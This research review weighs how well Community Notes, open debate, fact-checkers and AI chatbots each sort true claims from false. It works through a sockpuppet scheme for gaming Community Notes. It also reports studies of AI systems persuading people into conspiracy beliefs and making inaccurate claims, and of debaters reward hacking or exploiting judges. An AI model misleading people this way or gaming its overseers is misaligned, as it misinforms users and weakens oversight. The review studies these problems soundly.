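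People who write community notes often cite professional fact-checkers, so a platform that stops paying for fact-checks may end up with worse notes. Experiments can test whether fact-checkers or panels of ordinary people are more accurate.

### Agreement is not truth

Raters on X judge whether a note is helpful, and the algorithm measures whether raters in both camps find it so. Neither step checks whether the note is true. A comforting falsehood that 70% of each camp likes would score as well as note B, while a true note that one camp can't accept would score as badly as note A. The most divisive subjects probably produce many true notes of that kind. Bridging protects a minority from a majority's errors, but it also gives each camp something close to a veto over facts it dislikes.

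The veto matters less if readers understand that a missing note means nothing, but they may take it as a sign that the post is accurate. As for the notes that do appear, *Community Notes* cites emerging research suggesting that, at least in some domains, notes rated helpful also tend to be accurate.

The algorithm also measures disagreement along only one dimension. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) explains that X uses a single dimension to avoid overfitting, or mistaking random quirks in the ratings for real patterns. But people who agree about taxes can disagree about vaccines or a foreign war. A note could win support from left and right while dividing people along another dimension, and the algorithm might treat it as common ground.

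### Capture without an office

Dispersed systems have no minister to replace, but people can still capture them and use them for purposes other than accuracy. Bridging makes capture harder in one way, because a group gains little by recruiting more people who already vote with it. But it also gives more weight to each vote from the smaller camp. In the example above, with 80 majority raters and 20 minority raters, each minority vote moves the midpoint four times as much as a majority vote.

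An attacker could exploit this. Two of the 20 minority raters like note A. If the note's supporters created six accounts, built up a history of voting with the minority and then approved the note, 8 of 26 apparent minority raters would like it. The midpoint would rise from 0.50 to just over 0.60 and the note would appear, assuming that nothing else in the calculation changes and that X doesn't notice. *Gaming Consensus* (2026), a paper on coordinated manipulation, lists some of X's defences, including detecting cliques of accounts that rate together and delaying a decision while more people rate a note.

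An owner could also capture the process. Unlike science, Community Notes has an owner, X, which can change the threshold or close the programme. In February 2025 Elon Musk complained that governments and traditional media were gaming the notes and said he was working to fix it. He may have been right about the gaming, but his promise showed that one person could alter a process designed to have no one in charge. Open code would help outsiders notice such a change, but it would not let them reverse it.

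Wikipedia is harder to buy or take over, because anyone may copy its articles and start a rival site. It is still vulnerable to small groups of persistent editors, especially on obscure subjects and in languages with few volunteers. In prediction markets, a manipulator who pushes the price away from the likely outcome tends to lose money, since better-informed traders can profit by pushing it back. This protection is weaker if the manipulator can influence the person who decides how the contract pays out.

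### When the answer comes late or never

These systems correct themselves best when people soon find out who was right. A trader who misjudges next month's unemployment figure loses money next month. Engineers learn quickly that a bridge design is bad. A claim that foreign hiring pushes Singaporeans out of skilled jobs can't be tested this way, because nobody can observe the same economy without the foreign workers. Economists can still compare industries and periods, but each comparison rests on assumptions that other economists may reject, so the dispute can continue after the policy has ended.

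Community Notes lacks this kind of feedback even on easy questions. If a note turns out to be false, the formula doesn't automatically lower the scores of the people who approved it. They lose influence only if other raters change their minds. Wikipedia has to wait for its sources to notice a mistake, and academic disciplines can take decades to notice one.

A parent deciding about a vaccine or a court deciding a case can't wait that long and has to rely on the best provisional answer. A dispersed process can offer them a record of who has tested that answer and who still disputes it. The record is useful only if the people testing the answer find errors more often than they spread them.

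## Whether truth wins in open competition

Whether people find errors faster than they spread them is a question of fact, and researchers have tested parts of it. They have traced true and false stories on Twitter, set AI systems to argue people into and out of false beliefs, and staged debates before judges who know less than the debaters. The findings are easy to misread, because someone who says that truth wins may mean any of three things:

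- Truth usually wins. In most open contests, most people end up believing the true claim.
- Truth has some advantage over time. True claims gain believers faster than false ones, or lose them more slowly, when nothing else favours either side.
- Open competition does better than an arbiter would. People end up with more true beliefs than if the arbiter actually on offer ruled on the same claims.

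The marketplace-of-ideas argument depends on whether truth wins more often in open competition than under an official arbiter, because it is an argument about which arrangement to choose. If truth wins 80% of open contests but would win 95% under a good arbiter, the argument fails. It succeeds if truth wins 40% of open contests but would win only 30% under a bad arbiter, even though truth usually loses. This is why Mill could consistently oppose censors while denying that truth always triumphs.

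The marketplace-of-ideas argument depends on truth having some advantage in open debate. Without one, debate on a yes-or-no question would eventually leave people evenly split, and an arbiter whom people believed would only have to be right more than half the time to do better. Opponents of arbiters would then have to rely mainly on the transfer argument.

A small advantage for truth also leaves many people believing the falsehood. Suppose that each year 10% of the people who believe a falsehood switch to the truth, and 8% of those who believe the truth switch to the falsehood. The share who believe the truth settles where equal numbers switch each way, at 10 ÷ (10 + 8), or about 56%. If only 1% of those who believe the truth switched each year, the share would settle at about 91%.

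### How true and false stories spread

The best-known evidence against the idea that truth wins in open competition comes from Twitter. *The spread of true and false news online* (Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, 2018) traced about 126,000 cascades between 2006 and 2017, involving about 3 million people. A cascade starts when someone posts a claim and includes everyone who passes it on in an unbroken chain of retweets. The verdicts on the claims came from six fact-checking organisations, which agreed with one another at least 95% of the time.

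True stories rarely reached more than 1,000 people, while the top 1% of false cascades routinely reached between 1,000 and 100,000. True stories also took about six times longer than false ones to reach 1,500 people. People were an estimated 70% more likely to retweet a falsehood than a true story, after adjusting for the age, activity and following of the account that posted it. The gap was widest for political news.

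Vosoughi and colleagues suspected that false stories spread faster than true ones because they were more novel. The false stories differed more from what users had seen in the previous 60 days, and replies to them expressed more surprise and disgust. However, the researchers did not claim that novelty causes retweets. Automated accounts did not explain the difference, because they sped up true and false stories about equally. Popular accounts did not explain it either, because the users who spread falsehoods had fewer followers.

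False cascades were also deeper, with longer chains of retweets, and broader, with more people at each step. These differences disappeared when Juul and Ugander (2021), in *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size*, compared only true and false cascades of the same size. Bigger cascades are usually deeper and broader whatever they contain, so the original differences are not evidence that falsehoods travel differently from true news, passing from person to person instead of going out from one popular account.

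The reanalysis does not show that truth wins, because false cascades were still bigger on average, as Stanford Engineering's *How do you beat fake news?* notes. Juul and Ugander concluded that true and false news spread by similar mechanisms and differ mainly in infectiousness, roughly the chance that someone who sees a story passes it on. The 2023 paper *A study on information disorders on social networks* is consistent with this. In its analysis of Chilean Twitter, false content reached its first 3,000 users in two hours and true content in six, but the differences in depth and breadth were not statistically significant.

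A modest difference in how infectious two stories are can produce a large difference in how many times they are shared. Suppose each share of a true story leads to an average of 0.5 more shares. The average cascade is then 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 and so on, which adds up to 2 shares. If a false story is 70% more infectious, each share leads to an average of 0.85 more, and the average cascade is 1 ÷ (1 − 0.85), or about 6.7 shares, which is more than three times as large.

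These findings count against the idea that truth usually wins, but they cover an unusual set of stories. The true stories in the main data were doubtful enough for a fact-checker to investigate, so they may not resemble ordinary accurate news. People also retweet things they don't believe. If truth has an advantage over time, it would appear in what people still believe after corrections reach them, which retweets don't measure.

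### Whether true claims persuade better

Persuasion experiments measure belief directly. In 2024 Costello and colleagues reported that conversations with an AI system reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. But the AI argued only for the accurate side, so people might have been responding to the truth or just to a fluent, well-informed advocate.

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rate their belief in it from 0 to 100. Each participant then discussed the theory with an AI that the researchers had told to argue either for or against it. A separate fact-check rated 91% of the theories false.

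In the first of four experiments, with 1,092 participants, the researchers used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o with its safeguards removed. Belief in a conspiracy theory fell by 12.1 points when the AI argued against it and rose by 13.6 points when the AI argued for it, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Participants thought the AI that promoted the conspiracy had better arguments and was more collaborative than the one that argued against it. The ordinary version of GPT-4o produced similar results in the second experiment.

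Truth did have an advantage in some respects. Arguing against the theory moved 16% of participants by at least 40 points, while arguing for it moved only 7% that far. The researchers also gave the misled participants a second conversation, in which an AI rebutted the false claims. Their belief in the theory fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. This part of the experiment most resembles an open contest because participants heard both sides. But the rebuttal came last, and the researchers announced that the earlier AI had been misleading. A fairer test would vary the order and leave out the announcement.

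In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation. When the AI argued against the conspiracy, the share who would have posted in support of it fell by 23.9 percentage points. When the AI argued for it, the share rose by less than 9 points with three of the four models tested and fell with the fourth. This result is hard to reconcile with the Twitter data, where falsehoods spread further. Perhaps people are more careful when writing a post than when retweeting, or more careful in a survey than at home.

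Costello and colleagues also found that telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments cut its effect in favour of conspiracies from 11.9 points to 4.6, while barely changing its effect against them. The remaining effect suggests that an advocate can mislead people with true statements by choosing which ones to mention. A newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.2, mostly argued against the conspiracies even when the researchers told it to promote them. In both cases truth did better because somebody had restricted one side, not because the audience had become harder to fool.

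### More claims, fewer of them accurate

Most political positions are contestable, so researchers can't score them as true or false, but they can check the facts that people cite in support. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 AI models argue for positions on 707 political issues in conversations with 76,977 UK adults. They used AI, validated against professional fact-checkers, to rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models made.

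Giving people information persuaded them more than telling stories or appealing to their values. Models told to supply information shifted opinion by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 for models told simply to be persuasive. But the instruction also made some models less accurate. One version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time when told to supply information and 78% of the time otherwise. The researchers also trained a separate model to predict which of several replies would be most persuasive, and sent that reply. With open-source models, this raised persuasion by 2.3 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points.

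This doesn't mean that falsehoods persuade better. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but did not become significantly more persuasive. A model that makes more claims may simply make more mistakes. That is still a problem for an open market of ideas, because advocates who compete only to persuade will tend to adopt methods that make them less accurate, and their audiences won't punish them for it.

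A later comparison of AI with skilled humans found the same indifference to accuracy. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. AI shifted opinions by 4.6 percentage points more than debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and by 5.9 points more than professional canvassers. It also raised more than three times as much money for a charity as the canvassers did, so the effect went beyond survey answers.

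The AI was more persuasive than even the coached debaters, but this advantage disappeared when the researchers made it write messages as short and as slow as a debater's. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the restricted one about 12. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. The share of a speaker's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with the listener's sense that the speaker had lied.

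So the side that can produce the most claims seems to have the advantage, whether or not it is right. That advantage shrinks over time, but this does not necessarily help the truth. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

### Learning whom to trust

People who can't judge a claim might still learn which sources are usually right. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave participants 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then had them discuss five of them with an adviser. Some AI advisers always argued for the right answer, and others always argued for the wrong one.

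When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the reliable advisers 67% of the time and the unreliable ones 21% of the time. Without that feedback, advisers that were always wrong persuaded them more often (48%) than advisers that were always right (38%). Jones and colleagues found that true answers were easier to argue for only when participants were already very confident.

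This supports the idea that truth gains ground over time, but only where people find out who was right. The researchers who gave the feedback also already had the answers, so in effect they acted as an arbiter that publishes findings. In some markets people get feedback without an official, as when a used car breaks down, but someone who accepts a false account of why wages fell may never learn that it was false.

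### Two advocates and one judge

In most of these experiments only one side spoke. In an AI debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers before a judge who knows less than they do. Irving and colleagues proposed the method in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) plainly states the method's underlying assumption that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

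Researchers test the method on questions with known answers, assigning one debater the right answer and the other a wrong one. The debaters argue in rounds, and the judge then picks an answer. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which the judge talks to a single AI that argues for the wrong answer about half the time.

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge, and they argued by quoting limited amounts of it. They could concede smaller points but never their answer. The judge decided when to stop and gave each answer a probability. Judges did better with debate than with consultancy. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), judges in consultancy often went wrong because the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence.

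In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan and colleagues (2024) also hid the text from the judges, but used large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, as debaters. Making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate. This seems to be the reverse of what Hackenburg and colleagues found with a lone AI, whose claims became less accurate when they made it more persuasive. The two studies measured different things, but a plausible explanation is that persuasive skill does less damage when an equally skilled opponent can reply.

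Much of debate's benefit may also have come from the hidden text, which gave the debaters evidence that the judge lacked. Kenton and colleagues tested debate without hidden text in 2024. Judges again did better with debate than with consultancy, but not consistently better than judges who answered without help, according to a summary in Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*.

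*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) later tested debate on more contentious material. Two copies of GPT-4o, citing sources, argued for three rounds over whether a disputed factual claim was true. Human judges recorded a verdict and their confidence before and after the debate, and debate helped them assess the claims.

Carro and colleagues tested whether debate could correct people who start out wrong. They chose ten scientific and technological subjects that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft, and arranged for about half of the judges to begin with a mistaken general belief. Judges chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single consultant instead of a debate, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

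This is weaker evidence for debate than it looks. The judges who read debates started below 50%, so random guessing would also have raised their accuracy. The percentages also imply only about 92 judges for the debates and 80 for the consultancies, and a final gap of nine points between groups of that size could easily arise by chance. The result for small groups is more impressive. When the researchers combined the judges' answers and gave more weight to confident ones, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussion among the judges after the debate did not improve accuracy further.

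Debate did not reliably help AI judges. It raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. The researchers also had panels of seven AI judges discuss each debate. When all seven were copies of one model, judges in the minority abandoned a correct answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one 8.6% of the time. When the panel mixed models, they abandoned a correct answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8% of the time. This fits Rauch's view that people correct one another best when they have different biases.

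Two conditions may explain why the results vary so much. In tests on computer code and logic problems, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that a critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of simply accepting them. One critique gave most of the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference.

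Debate may also reward sincerity more than truth. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, models argued better for positions that matched their own beliefs, on questions with no known right answer. If that holds generally, it gives truth an advantage only when the debaters' beliefs are mostly accurate, because a debater that believes a common misconception would also argue for it well.

Developers can also train AI systems through debate by rewarding the debater that convinces an AI judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) compared this with ordinary reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which an AI judge scores answers without an opposing argument. Debate reduced reward hacking, in which a system earns high scores without doing the task well. But Carro and colleagues cite other work in which debaters learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses, so debate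 does not eliminate the problem.

### What the rules add

The rules of debate set several conditions that an open market leaves to chance. As in the trials that Goldman and Cox discussed, the same judge hears both sides. Each side gets the same number of turns and words, which removes the advantage of volume that made AI so persuasive against humans. The judge also has more reason to pay attention, because he or she has to reach a verdict.

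Somebody has to enforce these rules. A referee who checks that a quotation is genuine, or cuts off a speaker who has reached the word limit, doesn't need to know which side is right, so the job requires less wisdom than an arbiter's and carries less power. But whoever chooses the question still has a lot of influence, because a debate between two answers leaves out any others.

Full debates are also too slow for most of the claims people see in a day. If one good critique provides most of the benefit, attaching a critique to a claim and letting people read both would be a faster substitute. A Community Note does roughly this, although readers can ignore it and rarely check its sources as carefully as a judge should.

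### What follows for the three claims

| Findings | Truth usually wins | Truth has some advantage over time | Open competition beats an arbiter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread on Twitter | Count against it, at least for stories that attract fact-checkers | Show a disadvantage in sharing, but did not measure lasting belief | Leave it open, since an arbiter that rules slowly would also arrive too late |
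| One-sided persuasion | Count against it, since a skilled advocate can win with either side | Support it where people hear a correction or learn the answer | Suggest that competition works better when someone publishes reliable answers |
| AI debate | Support it weakly for human judges and unreliably for AI judges | Support it where both sides face the same limits and the judge checks their claims | Favour a contest with rules over one without, but included no arbiter |

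None of these experiments compared open competition with an arbiter, so the claim the marketplace argument depends on remains untested. Which does better probably depends on how quickly open debate corrects errors. Suppose an arbiter is right 75% of the time, persuades everyone to accept its verdicts, and prevents anyone from correcting its errors. Suppose open debate starts with half of people correct, and each year 10% of mistaken people and 1% of correct people change their minds. Open debate would overtake the arbiter in the ninth year. If 8% of correct people changed their minds each year, open debate would never catch up, because the share of people who are correct would level off at about 56%.

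An arbiter that published its verdicts without enforcing them might do better than either, since people would have its answers from the first day and critics could still correct them.

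## How accurate fact-checkers and official bodies are

The arbiter who was right 75% of the time was hypothetical, and a real arbiter's accuracy is hard to measure. Researchers would need to know the correct answers, which only a better arbiter could supply. They instead measure how often arbiters agree with one another or with panels of ordinary people, or how often arbiters later reverse their own rulings.

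These substitutes are all incomplete measures of accuracy. Suppose two fact-checkers rule on the same 100 yes-or-no claims and disagree about 20. One of them must be wrong each time they disagree, so they make at least 20 mistakes in 200 rulings, an error rate of at least 10%. The rate could be much higher, because both could be wrong about claims on which they agree. Counting reversals includes only mistakes found when someone reviews a ruling, so it would show no mistakes for a ministry that never reconsidered its rulings.

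### Agreement between fact-checkers

Fact-checkers are organisations, usually staffed by journalists, that publish verdicts on public claims. PolitiFact has six ratings, from "True" to "Pants on Fire", while The Washington Post's Fact Checker gives misleading statements between one and four "Pinocchios". Chloe Lim, a political scientist, compared the two in a 2018 paper on candidates in the 2016 US presidential election. She collected 1,178 checks by PolitiFact and 325 by the Post, according to an appendix by Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023). Only about 10% of the statements appeared in both collections. The two organisations agreed on obvious truths and falsehoods, but much less often on ambiguous statements.

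Lee and colleagues reached a more favourable result in their main paper, *"Fact-checking" fact checkers*. They used software to find claims that both PolitiFact and Snopes, a site best known for investigating rumours, had checked between 2016 and 2022. The two sites gave identical ratings to 521 of the 749 matching claims (69.6%). The researchers then read the other 228 to see why the ratings differed.

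| Reason for the different ratings | Claims |
|---|---|
| Snopes has categories that PolitiFact lacks, such as "Miscaptioned" | 98 |
| The fact-checkers focused on different parts of the claim | 59 |
| The claims were similar but not the same | 57 |
| Snopes said "Unproven" and PolitiFact said "False" at a different time | 13 |
| The verdicts contradicted each other | 1 |

The one contradiction concerned a 2014 column in which the politician Ben Carson wrote that "anyone" who took part in voter fraud should lose their citizenship and be deported. Snopes and PolitiFact both checked a later claim that he had said this about illegal immigrants. They agreed about what Carson had written, but Snopes thought he had meant immigrants and rated the claim "Mostly True", while PolitiFact thought "anyone" could include any American and rated it "Mostly False".

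The count of one conflict in 749 is generous to the fact-checkers because it leaves out 59 differences in focus. One of these concerned a claim that members of Congress had given themselves a 21% pay rise. Snopes rated it "False" because salaries had not changed since 2009, while PolitiFact rated it "Mostly False" because the budgets for members' offices had gone up. This is a mild disagreement, but it is about what the claim means, like the dispute over layoffs in Singapore. If we count every difference in focus as a disagreement and leave out the 57 pairs that weren't really the same claim, the rate is 60 in 692, or about 9%.

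Lim and Lee can both be right because they counted different things. Lim compared ratings along a scale, while Lee and colleagues counted two ratings as conflicting only when nothing else explained the difference. Lim also studied only statements by candidates, who often choose ambiguous words, while Snopes checks many suspected hoaxes that are plainly true or false.

Markowitz, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers*, compared the ratings that PolitiFact and the Washington Post gave to statements Donald Trump made as president. The correlation was 0.45, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. The two agreed almost perfectly on statements that PolitiFact rated "Pants on Fire", but the Post's Pinocchios for "Half True" statements looked almost random. For example, the Post gave four Pinocchios to Trump's claim that he had won awards for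 environmental protection, while PolitiFact rated it "Half True" because he had once received an award for donating land.

Markowitz and colleagues also report near-complete agreement on whether statements were true or false, but their data could not show this fully. The Post's database contained only statements the Post considered false or misleading. If PolitiFact rated a statement "Half True" and the Post thought it was true, the statement would be missing, and the researchers would count it as one the Post had not selected. Their best evidence is that only one of the 64 statements PolitiFact rated "True" or "Mostly True" appeared in the Post's database.

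When the journalism institute Poynter (2017) reported Lim's early results, it described rating statements as an editorial method, not a scientific one. PolitiFact's founder, Bill Adair, conceded that ratings were imperfect but defended them. The studies suggest that readers can rely on a fact-checker to spot a plain falsehood, but that the difference between two Pinocchios and three means little.

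### Choosing and dividing claims

Accurate verdicts can still give a misleading impression of how often someone is wrong. Suppose two senators each make 100 statements, 10 of them false. A fact-checker checks 10 statements from each and happens to pick 8 of the first senator's falsehoods and 3 of the second's. Every verdict is correct, but the first senator appears to be wrong 80% of the time and the second 30%, when the true rate for both is 10%.

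In *The Epistemology of Fact Checking*, one of the political scientists Uscinski and Butler's (2013) main complaints is about how fact-checkers choose which statements to check. Fact-checkers do not check a random sample, so their totals are weak evidence of who is more honest. PolitiFact's criteria include whether a statement seems misleading or sounds wrong, and what sounds wrong depends partly on what the listener already believes.

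Uscinski and Butler also objected to how fact-checkers divide up statements. Suppose a governor says, "I cut taxes and created 50,000 jobs." Taxes fell, but the state gained only 20,000 jobs. A fact-checker could rate the whole sentence "Half True", or check only the second part and rate it "False". The word "created" also implies that the governor caused the gain, when the jobs might have appeared under any governor. Uscinski and Butler criticised fact-checkers for rating predictions as well, before anyone could know whether they would come true. They thought all these habits came from assuming that facts are unambiguous and leave no room for real political debate.

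Michelle Amazeen, who studies political advertising, replied in *Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking* (2015) that critics of fact-checking had generalised too far from anecdotes. She reported that fact-checkers were highly consistent with one another. The American Press Institute's *Fact-checker agreement during U.S. presidential campaigns* covers 150 claims in adverts from the 2008 and 2012 campaigns, and shows agreement of between 95% and 100% for every combination of three leading fact-checkers.

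Uscinski (2015), in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking (Is Still Naïve)*, replied to Amazeen that fact-checkers might agree because they share political biases, not because they are all right. He also thought Amazeen had ignored the difference between verifiable facts and contestable claims about causes. A 2015 comparison by Morgan Marietta and colleagues, which Lee and colleagues summarise, supports him on the second point. The fact-checkers it compared agreed that climate change exists but disagreed about the consequences of the national debt.

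The selection problem is a reason to ignore rankings of politicians by honesty, but it doesn't show that any particular verdict is wrong. A reader who wants to know whether Congress raised its own pay can still use the fact-check. Shared bias among fact-checkers would be more serious because it could affect every verdict, and comparing their verdicts can't rule it out.

### Panels of ordinary people

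One way to look for shared bias is to ask people with other political views. Allen, Arechar and colleagues (*Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, 2021) took 207 articles that Facebook's software had selected, often because they looked false or were spreading widely. Three professional fact-checkers researched each one for up to half an hour. The researchers also paid 1,128 Americans to rate articles after reading only the headline and opening lines, then averaged the ratings of panels with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans.

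The three professionals agreed less than one might expect from the studies of published fact-checks. They all chose the same category ("true", "misleading", "false" or "can't tell") for 49% of articles, and each chose a different one for 9%. The correlation between their accuracy ratings was 0.62 overall, 0.69 for non-political articles and 0.56 for political ones.

A panel of eight people who could see the publisher's name had a correlation of 0.58 with the fact-checkers' average, which was not statistically different from 0.62. With 22 people, the correlation rose to 0.66. Allen and colleagues concluded that a small panel can match professionals for about 90 cents per article.

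That comparison overstates how well the panels did, because an average of three people's ratings has fewer quirks than one person's and is easier to match. When four experienced journalists rated the same articles, their average correlated at 0.81 with the fact-checkers' average. The panels did well, but professionals who did research agreed with one another more closely.

Democrats agreed with the fact-checkers more than Republicans did, even about non-political articles. This could mean that the fact-checkers leaned towards the Democrats or that the Republicans in this sample were worse at spotting false news. But politically balanced panels agreed with the fact-checkers about as well as panels of Democrats alone, which would be unlikely if the verdicts mainly reflected one party's opinions. The participants were not representative of Americans, though, and Facebook did not let the researchers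 audit how it had chosen the articles.

The panels also had more trouble with articles on which the professional fact-checkers disagreed. When sorting articles into true and not true, a panel of 26 matched the fact-checkers' most common verdict 83% of the time when the fact-checkers were unanimous, but 74% of the time when they were split. The lower figure partly reflects doubt about whether the most common verdict was right.

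### Reversals

In February 2021, after consulting the World Health Organization and other health bodies, Facebook added the claim that Covid-19 was man-made to its list of falsehoods about the disease and began removing posts that made it. On 26 May it stopped removing them, citing continuing investigations into the virus's origin. President Biden had announced the same day that he had ordered US intelligence agencies to look into the question again.

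Facebook's reversal did not mean that the virus was man-made. In August 2021 US intelligence agencies reported that it was not a biological weapon, and most of them thought, with low confidence, that it had not been genetically engineered. In 2025 a group of scientists advising the WHO concluded that the evidence favoured natural spread from animals, but they could not rule out a laboratory leak. Even a leaked virus could be natural, because laboratories also collect natural viruses. Facebook was wrong to treat an open question as settled and remove posts on one side of it.

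PolitiFact, which can rate claims but not remove them, made a similar mistake. In September 2020 it gave "Pants on Fire" to a virologist's claim that the virus was man-made. It withdrew the verdict in May 2021, explaining that it had relied partly on researchers who ruled out manipulation, a conclusion other scientists now disputed more widely. Unlike the posts that Facebook removed, the claim stayed available to readers during those eight months.

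For their 2013 review *A Decade of Reversal*, Vinay Prasad and colleagues examined the original articles published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* from 2001 to 2010. Of these, 363 tested a practice doctors already used. The new evidence contradicted the practice in 146 cases (40%), supported it in 138 (38%), and was inconclusive in the rest. For example, doctors commonly fitted stents, small tubes that hold arteries open, in patients with stable heart disease, but one trial found that adding stents to drug treatment did not reduce deaths or heart attacks in these patients.

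The 40% figure covers only medical practices that were tested, so it can't be applied to all of them. Researchers rarely run an expensive trial of something that nobody doubts, and the editors of a leading journal may prefer surprising results. Suppose 100 of 1,000 common practices are useless, and researchers test 60 of these and 90 of the other 900. They would contradict 60 of the 150 they tested, or 40%, although only 10% of all the practices were useless.

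The review still shows that expert consensus can be wrong on many questions at once, especially when it rests on a plausible theory or on observation without a controlled trial. It also shows doctors correcting such errors, which they could do because they were free to test accepted treatments and publish the results.

A reversal can itself be the mistake, as the CDC's change of position on vaccines and autism showed. Anyone who counts reversals to measure accuracy therefore also has to judge which of the two rulings was better.

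### AI systems as fact-checkers

Many people now ask a chatbot whether a claim is true instead of waiting for a journalist to check it. On X, users can tag Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, under any post. According to Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, "@grok is this true?" was the most common message Grok received in its first six months on the platform.

Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, analysed about 1.67 million requests made to the AI systems Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025. When both systems rated the same post, their ratings matched 52.6% of the time. In 13.6% of cases, one rated the post true and the other rated it false.

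The researchers also had human fact-checkers rate 100 of the posts. Grok agreed with them 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%, while the humans agreed with one another 64% of the time. The human figure is the sensible benchmark, since no system can consistently match people who disagree among themselves. The versions of Grok that xAI sells to software developers did about as well as the humans, so the weaker result may come from how X ran its bot. These figures are all for 2025 systems, and their makers have since released newer ones.

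Breaking news seems especially hard for AI chatbots. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) examined about 130,000 posts from the first days of the war and found that Grok gave inaccurate and contradictory answers. A journalist would also struggle in the first hours of a war, but could decline to publish a verdict.

In another test, 15 AI models struggled to predict PolitiFact's exact ratings for more than 6,000 claims, but did better when researchers gave them selected evidence, according to Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*. Requiring an exact match is harsh, because The Washington Post's fact-checkers could not reliably reproduce PolitiFact's middle ratings either. A model that rates a claim "Mostly False" when PolitiFact rated it "Half True" may not have made a factual mistake.

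Renault and colleagues found that the users who asked Grok for fact-checks were more often Republicans, and those who asked Perplexity were more often Democrats. Both groups were more likely to ask about posts by Republicans, and both systems were more likely to rate Republicans' posts inaccurate. The politics of Grok's owner, Elon Musk, can't easily explain its ratings, since he has campaigned for Republicans. But the two systems may have been trained on many of the same news sources, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if their sources were unrelated. Users also chose which posts to check, so the results don't show how accurate each party's posts are in general.

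People's politics can also affect whether they believe a fact-check. *@Grok Is This True?* also reports a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans, in which AI fact-checks improved the accuracy of people's beliefs about as much as professional ones do in other studies. Republicans and Democrats responded differently when they knew a fact-check came from Grok, but not when they knew it came from Perplexity. University of Colorado Boulder's *AI fact-checking works, but mostly for progressives* (2026) reports that in earlier experiments in the US and UK, AI fact-checkers reduced belief in false news more than human ones did, but mainly among progressives.

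*On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent* (2026) found instead that a chatbot's apparent politics did not change how well it reduced trust in false headlines. Its fact-checks changed people's trust in news even when the checks were wrong or inconclusive. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023) had already found, in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, that an AI's fact-checks could make people worse at telling true headlines from false ones. An AI that is usually right can therefore do harm on the claims it gets wrong, because its readers have no easy way to tell which those are.

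AI systems could also weaken the human work that researchers use to test them. Activity on Community Notes fell in the three months after Grok joined X, although other causes may have contributed. Duke Reporters' Lab's *2026 census* (2026) cites a survey of more than 100 fact-checking organisations worldwide, three quarters of which described themselves as financially vulnerable or in crisis. If many of them close, researchers will have fewer human verdicts to compare with an AI's.

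### Which claims arbiters can judge

Reliability depends more on the type of claim than on the type of arbiter.

| Type of claim | Evidence on reliability | Warning sign for the arbiter |
|---|---|---|
| A record can settle it, such as a salary or a quotation | Fact-checkers rarely contradict one another | Few needed, unless the wording is vague |
| Partly true, exaggerated or ambiguous | Ratings vary widely between fact-checkers | Colleagues choose different ratings |
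| A cause or a prediction | Fact-checkers disagreed about the effects of the national debt | The wording, such as "because of" or "will" |
| A new question with little evidence | Facebook and PolitiFact reversed themselves, and Grok contradicted itself | Experts lack direct evidence, even if they sound confident |
| Accepted practice that nobody has tested properly | Many medical practices failed when researchers tested them | Nobody can point to a good trial |

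Arbiters can sometimes tell when they don't know whether a claim is true. In April 2021 a rumour spread that the rapper DMX had received a Covid vaccine days before his heart attack. Snopes rated it "Unproven". Three days later PolitiFact cited that verdict and rated the rumour "False". The "Unproven" rating let Snopes avoid claiming more than it knew, but an arbiter that can only remove a post or leave it up has no such option.

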